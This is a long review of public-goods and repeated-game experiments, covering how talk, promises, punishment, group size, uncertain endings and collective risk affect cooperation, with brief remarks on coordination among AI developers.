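The last round is the best test of whether people keep promises for their own sake, because others can no longer respond to cheating by contributing less. Of the 32 students in Bochet and colleagues' face-to-face groups without punishment, 25 contributed everything in the tenth round. The average contribution of 7.81 implies that the other seven gave nothing. Those seven had mostly contributed until then, so some of them may have kept their word only while it benefited them.

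Hoenow and Pourviseh conclude from earlier research that commitments are the most important part of the effect, though commitments probably don't explain all of it. In a 2017 experiment by He, Offerman and van de Ven, conversation increased cooperation even though players were not allowed to make promises. Pavitt found that group members rarely said outright that they agreed to a plan. They more often showed their agreement by repeating or clarifying what the group would do, and almost nobody then broke it.

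Most likely, conversation makes people somewhat more willing to help each other, and a shared plan turns that willingness into a specific commitment that many feel obliged to keep. Conditional cooperators then keep contributing because they see others contributing.

### Agreeing on whom to punish

Talking raises contributions even where punishment is impossible, so agreement on whom to punish can't be the main reason it works. Such agreement might still make punishment less wasteful, which would fit Alsobay and colleagues' finding that chat was the best predictor of whether punishment raises earnings. Bochet and colleagues expected talking to stop players from punishing generous contributors, but found no sign that it did.

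Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether groups could learn to coordinate punishment over a much longer period. Each group of ten students sat around a table and played ten rounds, with cardboard boxes hiding their choices. They could contribute up to 50 cents a round, and the experimenters doubled the pot, which gave an MPCR of 0.2. In every round, players could write anonymous messages, which an experimenter read aloud.

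A player who gave nothing saved 40 cents. Each player who chose to punish fined every low contributor 10 cents, so it took four punishers to cancel the gain from free-riding. One punisher achieved little, and more than four were usually unnecessary.

In two experiments, a new group took over after each session. In one, with 720 students, each new group received written advice from the previous group. In the other, with 830 students, some players came back for another session, and the experimenter announced which messages came from them. Baum and Richerson ran 11 such chains of groups, and the price of punishing was fixed in nearly all of them.

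In all four chains where punishing cost 1 cent, the number of punishers first fell to a low level, then rose over several groups and settled near the number required. Over the last three groups in each chain, an average of 4.2 players punished in each round. When punishing was free, the average was 8.2, about twice as many as necessary. At 2 or 5 cents, punishment mostly stayed too rare to deter free-riding.

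Messages seem to have helped only modestly. In the 1-cent chains of the first experiment, the balance of messages for and against punishing explained between 17 and 27 percent of the variation in how many people punished in the next round. In the second experiment, newcomers ignored a single returning player who called for punishment. When two returning players called for it, the share of newcomers who punished rose from 14 to 38 percent.

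All the groups could send messages, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned to coordinate without messages. Contributions were also high from the start in most groups. The clearest result is that messages did not produce lasting coordination when punishing cost even a few cents.

### When promises hold

In nearly all of these experiments, the players have the same payoffs and would all gain if everyone cooperated, so they have little to argue about except whether to trust each other. Talk can do harm when some players can gain at others' expense. Kitakaji and colleagues describe an experiment by Abbink and colleagues (2018) in which any two of three players could exploit the third. When two could talk privately, the third expected to be exploited and contributed less. Colluding firms also use talk to cooperate at their customers' expense, which is one reason antitrust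 law limits what rivals, including AI companies, may agree to.

Promises also carry information only if enough of the people who make them are sincere. Not everyone has to be, because a selfish player may keep a promise while the others' cooperation is worth more than the gain from cheating. But this incentive disappears in the last round, and it is weaker when there is more to gain from breaking the agreement. In Ostrom and colleagues' experiment, players with 25 tokens to invest broke their word more than twice as often as those with 10.

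Finally, players need to be able to compare what people do with what they promised. Pavitt found that groups preserved a shared resource better when they agreed to take a specific number of points each round than when they agreed to take only a small amount. Specific numbers also let the groups in Ostrom and colleagues' experiments police their agreements without seeing individual decisions, because they knew what the total should be. If the reported total had been unreliable, they could not have told a broken promise from an error in the record.

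## Do larger groups cooperate less?

Most of the groups described so far had between two and ten members, but many real public goods depend on far more people. Social scientists have long suspected that larger size alone makes cooperation harder. The best-known version of this argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who wrote in 1965 that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

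Olson reasoned that in a small group, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough that paying for the whole public good is worthwhile. Members also know each other and notice who doesn't help. In a large group, nobody notices a single contribution. Olson compared someone who contributes anyway to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail, and thought that even unselfish people would see no point in giving.

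A public-goods game cannot test the first part of this argument. *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) points out that contributing alone never pays in the game, whatever the size of the group. Experimenters can, however, test whether people who contribute in small groups stop doing so in large ones.

### Two ways to enlarge a group

Olson's claim combines two changes, an increase in the number of members and a decrease in what each contribution returns to its contributor. The second doesn't always follow from the first. Suppose that a group of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, grows to 40 members. An experimenter can keep the MPCR the same, or keep the total return (the MPCR multiplied by the number of players) the same:

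| Group | MPCR | Total return per token | Contributor's loss per token | Each player earns if all contribute 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 32 |
| 40 players, same MPCR | 0.4 | 16 | 0.6 | 320 |
| 40 players, same total return | 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 32 |

As a group grows, the MPCR stays the same if extra users take nothing away from the others, as with a flood warning, but falls if people share a limited benefit, as on a crowded road.

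Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the two changes by using groups of 4 and 10 and two levels of the MPCR. Players contributed these shares of their endowments on average:

| MPCR | 4 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 46% |

At a given marginal per capita return (MPCR), the larger groups contributed about as much as the smaller ones or more. But when the total return was 3 for both groups, four players with an MPCR of 0.75 contributed 50 percent, while ten players with an MPCR of 0.3 contributed 29 percent. Isaac and Walker concluded that larger groups contribute less when the return to each member shrinks, and found no statistical support for an effect of group size alone.

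### Groups of 40 and 100

Ten people are still a small group. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) therefore ran games with up to 100 players. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, calculated the average contributions from the original data:

| MPCR | 4 players | 10 players | 40 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
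| 0.3 | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

Large groups contributed more than small ones at the low MPCR and about as much at the high one. One likely reason is that their members had far more to gain from cooperating. At an MPCR of 0.3, full cooperation added 10 cents per round to each player's earnings in a group of four and $14.50 in a group of 100.

Paying 100 people in cash was expensive and no laboratory could seat them all, so most players in these experiments were students who logged in once every few days and earned up to three points towards a course grade. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing. In the groups of 100, between 35 and 45 percent of players missed each of the later rounds, so those who did take part must have given roughly half of their tokens or more. As a check, Isaac and colleagues ran three 40-player groups in the usual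 way, for cash and in a single session, and these groups contributed even more.

Groups of 40 cooperated much less when the MPCR was only 0.03. Contributions started lower and fell quickly, and in the one group that played for cash, they fell to about 5 percent by the fifth round and zero by the tenth. This looks like the collapse Olson predicted, but the total return was only 1.2, so even full cooperation would have raised earnings by just a fifth.

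### When smaller groups do better

Nosenzo and colleagues suspected that earlier experimenters had missed the advantages of small groups by rarely using fewer than four players. They had 364 students in Nottingham play ten rounds in fixed groups:

| MPCR | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | – | – | 11% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 72% | 55% | 65% | 49% |

There are no groups of two or three at an MPCR of 0.3 because contributing would not have benefited the group.

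At the low MPCR, groups of eight again contributed more than groups of four. At the high MPCR, pairs contributed the most and groups of eight the least, although groups of three don't fit a steady decline with group size. All the high-MPCR groups began by contributing between 71 and 77 percent, so the larger groups were just as willing to cooperate at first, but their contributions fell faster.

Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that adding members to a group has two opposite effects. It increases the benefit of each contribution, which encourages people to give, but it also makes cooperation harder to sustain. When contributions start high, they have little room to rise, so the second effect is easier to see.

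The second effect could arise partly because a single free-rider can spoil cooperation, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. If a quarter of people are free-riders, a random pair has a 56 percent chance of containing none (0.75²), while a group of eight has a 10 percent chance (0.75⁸).

But a free-rider also does less damage in a larger group. The free-rider who cut three matchers' contributions by a third each round would cut those of 99 matchers by only about 1 percent. The damage therefore depends on the share of free-riders, which need not rise with group size. Contributions in large groups should fall at about the same rate as in a typical small group, but large groups are much less likely to avoid the decline by luck.

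### A hundred players at once

Weimann and colleagues ran large groups under ordinary laboratory conditions by connecting four German laboratories over the internet, with a silent video link so that players could see that the others were real. The 5,160 students each played one ten-round game with 120 euro cents a round. After every round, they learned the group's average contribution but not individual contributions.

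The table shows average contributions over all ten rounds in the connected groups. Each figure comes from eight groups.

| MPCR | 8 players | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | – | – | – | – | 11.1% | 13.4% |
| 0.04 | – | – | 10.3% | 15.5% | 20.2% | 22.8% |
| 0.06 | – | 12.0% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 26.0% | – |
| 0.12 | – | – | 25.6% | 30.6% | – | – |
| 0.25 | 26.9% | – | – | – | – | – |

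Contributions rise from left to right, with one small exception, so larger groups cooperated more at a fixed MPCR. Contributions also rise sharply with the MPCR. In groups of 100, raising the MPCR from 0.02 to 0.04 increased contributions by 70 percent, even though contributors still lost at least 96 percent of every cent they gave.

When each unit contributed returned a total of 2 units to the group, groups of 100 contributed 13.4 percent, half as much as groups of eight. Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide a public good as well as small ones, because groups of 100 with a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.04 contributed nearly as much as groups of eight with an MPCR of 0.25. But that comparison favours the large groups, whose total return was 4 rather than 2. In the last round, groups of eight gave 12.6 percent, while groups of 100 gave 7.7 percent at an MPCR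 of 0.04 and 3.7 percent at 0.02.

Among the larger groups, however, size made little difference once the total return was fixed. Groups of 20, 30 and 60 with a total return of 1.2 all contributed between 10 and 12 percent, and groups of 30 and 60 with a total return of 3.6 contributed about 26 percent. A shrinking MPCR may therefore reduce contributions mostly as a group grows from a few members to a few dozen. Earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments fit this idea. Nosenzo and colleagues report that when experimenters fixed the cost and total benefit of cooperating, people cooperated less in larger groups, but that in some studies the decline soon levelled off.

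Average contributions also varied more among small groups, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across the groups of eight, compared with 3 across the groups of 100 at an MPCR of 0.04. A small group's success depends heavily on who happens to be in it, whereas a group of 100 usually resembles the population it comes from.

### The gap between private and group return

To explain how the MPCR and group size interact, Weimann and colleagues proposed looking at the gap between the MPCR and the level at which contributions start to benefit the group:

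**gap = MPCR − 1 ÷ number of players**

In a group of four, contributions benefit the group once the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) is above 0.25, so an MPCR of 0.4 exceeds this threshold by 0.15. In a group of 100, the threshold is 0.01, and an MPCR of 0.04 exceeds it by 0.03. This difference equals the average member's net gain from one contributed token. In the group of four, the players together receive 1.6 tokens for each token contributed, a net gain of 0.6, or 0.15 each.

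Weimann and colleagues argue that a wider gap makes the advantage of cooperating easier to notice, but that widening it further matters less once the advantage is obvious. This would explain Isaac and Walker's results. At an MPCR of 0.3, going from 4 to 10 players widens the gap from 0.05 to 0.20, and contributions more than doubled. At an MPCR of 0.75, the same increase in players widens the gap from 0.50 to 0.65, and contributions barely changed.

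After their first experiments, Weimann and colleagues proposed that contributions depend on the gap between the marginal per capita return (MPCR) and 1/N, where N is the group size. They then tested this with eight new combinations of group size and MPCR. Groups of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06 and groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02 both have a gap of 0.01, and they contributed 12.0 and 13.4 percent. In 8 of 12 statistical comparisons, a model based on the gap fitted the results better than any of the alternatives.

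The gap is a useful summary but a weaker explanation. Nobody measured what players had noticed, and the gap doesn't account for the results in Nottingham, where pairs contributed much more than groups of eight despite having a smaller gap (0.25 versus 0.625).

### How many contributors does it take to gain?

Another way to compare groups is to ask how many players must contribute together before they do better than if nobody had contributed. Each contributor gives up one token and receives the MPCR for every contributor in the coalition, so the contributors gain if:

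**number of contributors × MPCR > 1**

If two people each contribute one token at an MPCR of 0.4, each gets back 0.8 tokens. If three do, each gets back 1.2, so the smallest profitable coalition is three people. At an MPCR of 0.04, 25 contributors exactly break even, so the smallest profitable coalition is 26.

The size of the whole group doesn't appear in the condition. If the MPCR stays at 0.4 while the group grows from 4 players to 40, three contributors are still enough, and they make up 7.5 percent of the group instead of 75 percent. If the total return stays at 1.6, the group of 40 needs 26 contributors instead of three, although 26 is a slightly smaller share of the group, at 65 percent.

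Such a coalition is also fragile. If 26 of the 40 players each contribute all 20 of their tokens, they earn 20.8 each, compared with 20 if nobody had contributed. The other 14 earn 40.8 each. If one member leaves the coalition, that player earns 40 and the remaining 25 earn only 20 each.

Douglas Davis and Charles Holt suggested in 1993 that people would contribute more when a smaller share of the group could form a profitable coalition. Weimann and colleagues found that this share predicted contributions nearly as well as the gap did, and predicted individual choices in the first round slightly better. But the share can't be the whole explanation, because Isaac and Walker saw no increase in contributions at an MPCR of 0.75, where the necessary share falls from half of a 4-player group to a fifth of a 10-player group.

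### Watching and agreeing

Players in these experiments chose their contributions separately, so they did not have to form a coalition. Groups outside the laboratory might have to negotiate one. Suppose that each member independently has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to join. The chance that everyone agrees would then be 86 percent for a coalition of three, but only 26 percent for a coalition of 26.

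Free-riders are also harder to catch in larger groups. Carpenter notes in *Punishing free-riders* that as a group grows, each member finds it harder to watch all the others, so free-riders have less reason to fear punishment. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who looks guilty by mistake. At the error rate in the Sydney experiment, if everyone contributed, at least one member would look guilty in more than 98 percent of rounds in a group of 40, compared with 27 percent in a group of three.

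Talk may be a partial exception, since Balliet's review found that it raised cooperation more in larger groups.

### Punishment in groups of 40

To find out whether peer punishment still works in a large group, Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2011), in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, had 560 students in Hangzhou play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and punishment worked at the usual three-to-one rate. The figures below average the sessions that started with punishment and those that ended with it:

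| Group | MPCR | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Tokens each player spent on punishing, per round | Lowest contributors punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players | 0.4 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 players | 0.4 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 3.0 | 73% |
| 40 players | 0.04 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 41% |

"Lowest contributors" are those in roughly the bottom quarter of their group in a given round.

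With the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) fixed, punishment raised contributions by the same amount in groups of 4 and 40, but players in the larger groups spent more than three times as much on it. With the total return fixed, players in groups of 40 spent about as much on punishment as those in groups of 4, but it raised contributions less. By the last round, there was only weak evidence that it still raised contributions in these larger groups.

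Xu and colleagues attribute the waste to poor coordination. Suppose a quarter of a group contributes little and every other member buys one punishment point. In a group of four, the one low contributor receives all three points. In a group of 40, thirty punishers must divide their points among ten low contributors without knowing what the others will do. If each chooses a target at random, about 41 percent of the low contributors receive fewer than three points, while others receive more than is needed to change their behaviour.

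Punishment can still raise net earnings when the total return is large. If every token spent on punishing reduced the target's earnings by the full amount, the averages imply that punishment raised earnings from about 165 to 235 tokens a round in the 40-player groups with an MPCR of 0.4. It made almost no difference in the groups of four and slightly reduced earnings in the large groups with an MPCR of 0.04. The published version, *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of Punishment* (2013), likewise concluded that at a fixed MPCR, groups of 40 gained more from punishment than groups of four.

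The experiment had only six groups of 40 at each MPCR, and players could see what everyone had contributed, which removed one of the main difficulties of large groups. Carpenter had earlier varied whom players could monitor in groups of five and ten. According to Xu and colleagues, punishment raised contributions there at both sizes, but limits on monitoring sometimes reduced them.

### Which groups does the laboratory misrepresent?

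The anonymous public-goods game is probably a better model of large groups than of small ones, a point Weimann and colleagues make about their own field. People in a large population mostly don't know each other and can't all talk, much like players at separate computers. Members of real small groups usually can talk, and they care what the others think of them. Olson was optimistic about small groups partly because of these advantages, which experimenters deliberately remove.

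Five minutes of conversation doubled contributions in Bochet and colleagues' groups of four. This suggests that small groups do poorly in silent, anonymous games largely because of the laboratory conditions, which also explain much of their apparent similarity to large groups. Olson's optimism about small groups does not depend on those conditions.

His pessimism about large groups was not based on experiments either, and the experiments contradict only its strongest form. Groups of 100 contributed even when each token returned almost nothing to its contributor, but their contributions fell from less than 40 percent of their endowments at the start to less than 8 percent by the end. Large groups can contribute much more when each contribution greatly benefits the group, as Isaac and colleagues' groups did at an MPCR of 0.3.

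There are few leading AI developers, so their number may matter less than whether they can observe each other and make agreements. Even two firms may lack the main advantage of a small group if they can't check each other's work.

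## Does expecting to meet again sustain cooperation?

Rivals who meet repeatedly can respond in kind to cooperation or free-riding, without fines or a formal agreement. Whether this can keep selfish players cooperating depends partly on what they know about when the game will end.

### A known last round

When selfish players know which round is last, they have no reason to contribute in it. That removes the reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*, and the conclusion is the same whether the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand.

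The argument holds only if every player is sure that the others are selfish and will reason the same way. In a 1982 model by David Kreps and his colleagues, a selfish player who thinks the others might reciprocate has a reason to cooperate early and defect near the end.

Backward induction needs a last round to start from, and a known upper limit on the number of rounds provides one. If selfish players know that the game will end at random but can't last longer than 20 rounds, they can reason backward from round 20.

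### How likely must another round be?

Suppose that each round has a fixed chance, the *continuation probability*, of being followed by another. Suppose also that every player uses a strategy called *grim trigger*, contributing everything until somebody contributes less, then nothing for the rest of the game.

In the earlier four-player example, each player earns 32 tokens a round while everyone contributes. A player who defects earns 44 in that round and 20 in every later one. The defector therefore gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in each later round.

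If the continuation probability is p, players can expect p/(1 − p) more rounds. At 0.5, they can expect one more, so a player who defects gains 12 tokens and can expect to lose 12. At 0.75, they can expect three more, so the expected loss rises to 36 tokens while the gain stays at 12.

In a group of *n* players, defecting gains 1 − MPCR for each token withheld and loses *n* × MPCR − 1 in each later round. Writing *p* for the continuation probability, defecting doesn't pay if:

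**1 − MPCR ≤ (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (n × MPCR − 1)**

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* and collecting the terms with *p* gives:

**p ≥ (1 − MPCR) ÷ (MPCR × (n − 1))**

For four players and an MPCR of 0.4, the threshold is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. Above it, full contribution is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Contributing nothing in every round is also an equilibrium, so the condition shows only that selfish players could cooperate.

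Players who care less about later earnings need a higher continuation probability to sustain cooperation. If a firm is 90 percent sure of another round but values the next round's earnings at 90 percent of this round's, the number to use in the formula is 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9).

The effect of group size again depends on whether the total return or the MPCR stays the same:

| Players | Threshold with a total return of 1.6 | Threshold with an MPCR of 0.4 |
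|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | – |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| As the group keeps growing | approaches 0.625 | approaches 0 |

There is no threshold for two players at an MPCR of 0.4 because contributing would not benefit the pair.

With a fixed total return, most of the increase comes before the group reaches ten members. With a fixed MPCR, cooperation appears easier to sustain in larger groups, because a defector has more to lose. But the formula assumes that everybody notices a single defection and then stops contributing. In a group of 40, 39 people would have to give up large gains because of one defector, which is hard to believe.

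### Partners and strangers

Experiments that compare partners with strangers test whether expecting to meet again changes what people do. Early results conflicted, with strangers contributing more than partners in Andreoni's experiment and less in Croson's. Both studies had few independent observations because strangers influence each other indirectly as they move between groups, so a whole session of strangers counts as only one.

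In *Conditional Cooperation and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* (2000), Keser and van Winden used ten groups of partners and six sessions of strangers. The 160 students in Amsterdam played 25 rounds in groups of four, with 10 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.5. After each round, they saw only their group's total contribution.

Partners contributed an average of 4.53 tokens and strangers 1.90. Partners gave more from the first round, before seeing what anyone else would do. Their contributions stayed fairly high until falling sharply in the last few rounds, while strangers' contributions declined throughout the game. One in five strangers never contributed anything, compared with one of the 40 partners.

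The early gap suggests that people contribute more when they expect to meet again, although Keser and van Winden note that partners may also have identified more with their group. The late drop is easier to attribute to the approaching end. It also shows that players don't reason backward from the last round all the way to the first, even though many recognise the end when it is close.

Meeting again did not guarantee cooperation. The most successful group of partners contributed an average of 9.45 tokens, while the least successful contributed 1.00. Groups with high contributions at the start mostly kept them high (rank correlation 0.91).

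Between the first and last rounds, when players changed their contributions after giving more or less than the others' average, they moved towards that average just over 80 percent of the time, whether they were partners or strangers. If players had matched others mainly to influence later rounds, partners should have done so more often than strangers.

### Known and uncertain endings

In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) compared known endings with a random one. They put 180 American students into fixed groups of four, with five tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.5. Some groups knew they would play six rounds, and others knew they would play 11. For the remaining groups, an experimenter threw a die after every round and stopped the game on a six. The continuation probability was therefore 5/6, far above the threshold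 of 1/3, and the expected length was six rounds.

| Average contribution, out of 5 tokens | Six rounds | Eleven rounds | Random ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three rounds | 2.64 | 2.49 | 2.78 |
| Last three rounds | 1.89 | 0.98 | 2.75 |
| Whole game | 2.26 | 1.88 | 2.72 |

Contributions did not differ significantly between groups with a known ending and groups with a random ending in any of the first five rounds. A gap opened as the known endings approached, and by round 11 the groups with a known ending gave 0.48 tokens. Only three of the 15 groups with a random ending reached that round, but the groups that reached the later rounds had not been unusually generous earlier.

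Even with a random ending, groups contributed little more than half of what they could have. Players also did not respond significantly to what the others had just contributed, although they would be expected to if the threat of retaliation were sustaining cooperation. That estimate is imprecise because many of the games were short.

*An Experimental Study of Finitely and Infinitely Repeated Linear Public Goods Games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) found no consistent difference in overall cooperation between games with a known last round and games that ended at random. According to Anderson and colleagues, the players took part in 15 games in groups of two or four. Each game lasted either exactly five rounds or a random number, with a 0.8 probability of continuing after each round. Contributions dropped much more in the last round when players knew it was the last. A 2014 experiment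 by Tan and Wei found similar results in groups of five, with games that lasted either ten rounds or a random number with a continuation probability of 0.9.

In all three experiments, a known ending reduced cooperation near the end, but an uncertain ending did not consistently raise cooperation over the whole game.

A random ending is also hard to create in a laboratory because sessions can't run indefinitely. Anderson and colleagues ran short of time with three groups after round 10 or 11 and had to announce a much lower chance that the game would continue.

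### Is it enough that cooperation could pay?

Far more experiments have tested this with pairs. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants who played prisoner's dilemmas. Most of the games had random endings, and the rest lasted a single round. Participants played several games in a row, usually with a new partner each time. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round of a game:

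| Game | Cooperation could not be an equilibrium | Cooperation could be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% |

Even when cooperation could be an equilibrium, about half of the players still defected after plenty of practice, so that condition is not sufficient. But it does seem to be necessary for cooperation to last. In an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium.

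Cooperation varied widely between versions of the game, which the averages don't show. In two versions, the continuation probability was 0.75, above the 0.5 threshold, so selfish players could have cooperated in both. In the first, a player who cooperated alone lost as much as mutual cooperation would have gained them. In the second, a lone cooperator lost eight times as much. By the seventh game, 40 percent of players cooperated in the first version and nobody did in the second.

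The threshold is calculated as if everyone else will cooperate, so it leaves out that loss. In the four-player public-goods game, a single free-rider ends cooperation after the first round, and anyone who contributed in that round loses 12 tokens. Contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that all three of the others will use grim trigger is at least (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, where *p* is the continuation probability. When *p* is 0.5, a player must be certain that the others will use it. A one in three chance is enough when *p* is 0.75, and one in nine when it is 0.9.

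Dal Bó and Fréchette used a similar test for pairs. They asked whether a player who thought their partner equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect would expect to earn more by cooperating than by defecting. By the fifteenth game, 63 percent of players cooperated in games that passed this test, compared with 20 percent in games that failed it. Some games that passed still had little cooperation. Rates were high only when even a player with serious doubts about their partner would expect to earn more by cooperating.

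The prospect of meeting again increased cooperation more as people gained experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the probability of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first repeated game and 61 points in their fifteenth. Experiments in which people play only one repeated game may therefore understate how experienced rivals would respond to the prospect of meeting again. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó also found that pairs of experienced players cooperated more when the game ended at random than when they knew which round would be last, with the same expected number of rounds.

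### Why reciprocity is blunter in groups

In a pair, a player who stops cooperating hurts only the partner who defected. In a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4, if a player withholds 20 tokens in response to one free-rider, the free-rider loses 8 tokens and the two other contributors lose 16 between them. In a group of 40 with one free-rider, the other contributors bear about 97 percent of the loss.

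Those people may then retaliate too. If they see only the group's total, as in Keser and van Winden's experiment, they can't tell whether it fell because someone was free-riding or because someone was responding to a free-rider. A contributor can keep giving to avoid starting such a collapse, but then the free-rider faces no penalty.

Uncertainty about the other players also makes cooperation harder to sustain in larger groups. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.75, the total return is 1.6, and each of the other players independently either uses grim trigger or free-rides. In a group of four, contributing is worthwhile if each of the others is at least 69 percent likely to use grim trigger. In a group of 40, each must be more than 98 percent likely to do so.

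Work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson on how reciprocity could have evolved, cited in Henrich and Boyd (2001), suggests that reciprocity can rarely sustain cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are closely related. That work concerns what natural selection favours over many generations, so it is consistent with groups of 100 students contributing something for ten rounds. But it suggests that large groups need something besides reciprocity to keep cooperating, such as sanctions aimed at individuals.

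### When people defect by accident

Grim trigger also lets a single accident end cooperation for good. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people respond when choices sometimes go wrong. They had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 7/8 chance after each round that the game would continue. In the main versions, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8. Players knew this probability and were told when their own choice had been reversed, but not whether a partner had defected on purpose.

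The errors in this experiment changed players' actions and therefore their earnings, unlike those in the Sydney experiment on punishment, which affected what players saw.

If two players both intend to cooperate and the error rate is 1/8, at least one of them will defect by accident in 23 percent of rounds. A pair using grim trigger would have a 12 percent chance of getting through eight rounds without an accident. *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move, also handles errors badly. After one accident, two players who use it take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the pattern.

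Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. When the benefit was 3 points, the threshold would have been 0.67 without errors, so selfish players could have cooperated in equilibrium. The errors ruled out that equilibrium, and players cooperated in only 32 percent of rounds. In the other three versions, where cooperation could still be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49 to 61 percent of rounds.

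Fudenberg and colleagues call a strategy *lenient* if it doesn't retaliate after the first defection, and *forgiving* if it returns to cooperation after retaliating. They measured both at three error rates with the 8-point benefit:

| | No errors | Error rate of 1/16 | Error rate of 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
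| Went back to cooperating after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Players were more patient when a defection might have been an accident, and at the lower error rate this kept cooperation as high as it was without errors. In the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, and many were also forgiving. Players who always defected did poorly in those versions but earned the most when the benefit was only 3 points.

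A partner can take advantage of leniency. One popular strategy, *tit-for-two-tats*, retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating would never deliberately trigger retaliation, and would earn more than by cooperating every time. A lenient version of grim trigger, which permanently stops cooperating after two consecutive rounds with a defection, was an equilibrium at the 8-point benefit.

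Colin Camerer and his colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 2016, according to the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's online record of replications. However, the results are for pairs. At the same error rate, a group of four would have at least one accident in 41 percent of rounds, so it would need more patience than a pair. That patience would also make deliberate free-riding harder to recognise.

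### When one round can be decisive

So far, defecting has brought about the same gain in every round. If one round offers a much larger gain, losing the others' cooperation afterwards may no longer be enough to deter anyone. To show this, the threshold can be written in terms of earnings:

**p ≥ (temptation − cooperation) ÷ (temptation − no cooperation)**

*Temptation* is what a player earns by being the only one to defect, *cooperation* is what each earns if everyone contributes, and *no cooperation* is what each earns if nobody does. In the game with four players, these are 44, 32 and 20 tokens, which again gives a threshold of 0.5. Raising only the temptation payoff has this effect:

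| Temptation payoff | One-time gain from defecting | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 48 | 0.80 |
| 140 | 108 | 0.90 |
| 1,220 | 1,188 | 0.99 |

At a continuation probability of 0.9, players can expect nine more rounds, and cooperation in those rounds is worth 9 × 12 = 108 tokens to each of them. A selfish player will defect in any round where defecting gains more than that, even if everyone has cooperated until then. Unless the game is certain to continue forever, a large enough gain from defecting will outweigh the value of future cooperation.

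In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, players cooperated less when defecting gained them more. When each round had a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, 87 percent of players cooperated if defecting gained them a third as much as mutual cooperation was worth in a round. The share fell to 70 percent if defecting gained them the same amount, and to 30 percent if it gained them about two and a half times as much. These games also differed in what a lone cooperator lost, and the gain from defecting didn't change from round to round, so they don't directly test the effect of a single decisive round.

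A decisive round can also undermine cooperation in earlier rounds. If everyone knows that round 8 will be decisive and that nobody will cooperate afterwards, round 8 is in effect a known last round, and backward induction removes the reason to cooperate in rounds 1 to 7. A firm or state might reason this way if it expected one advance in AI to give it a permanent lead over its rivals.

The damage is smaller if nobody can predict when the decisive round will come. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.9, each new round has a one in ten chance of being decisive, and players find out only when it begins. The chance of another ordinary round is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above the 0.5 that four players need, so they could cooperate until the decisive round arrived. If each new round had a one in two chance of being decisive, the chance of another ordinary round would fall to 0.45, and selfish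 players would have no reason to cooperate even in the ordinary rounds.

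## Does the threat of a shared catastrophe make groups cooperate?

In the games described so far, a group that free-rides misses out on a gain. Some public goods instead prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone, such as a pandemic or abrupt climate change. Experimenters study these with the *collective-risk game*, in which, if the group misses a contribution target, everyone will probably lose the money they kept.

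Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the game in 2008. Six players started with €40 each and played ten rounds. In every round, each player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account and then saw what the others had given. The target was €120, half of the group's money. If the group reached it, players took home whatever they had kept. If the group missed it, they lost it all with a probability they knew from the start.

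When the probability of catastrophe was 90 percent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 percent, one of ten did, and at 10 percent, none did.

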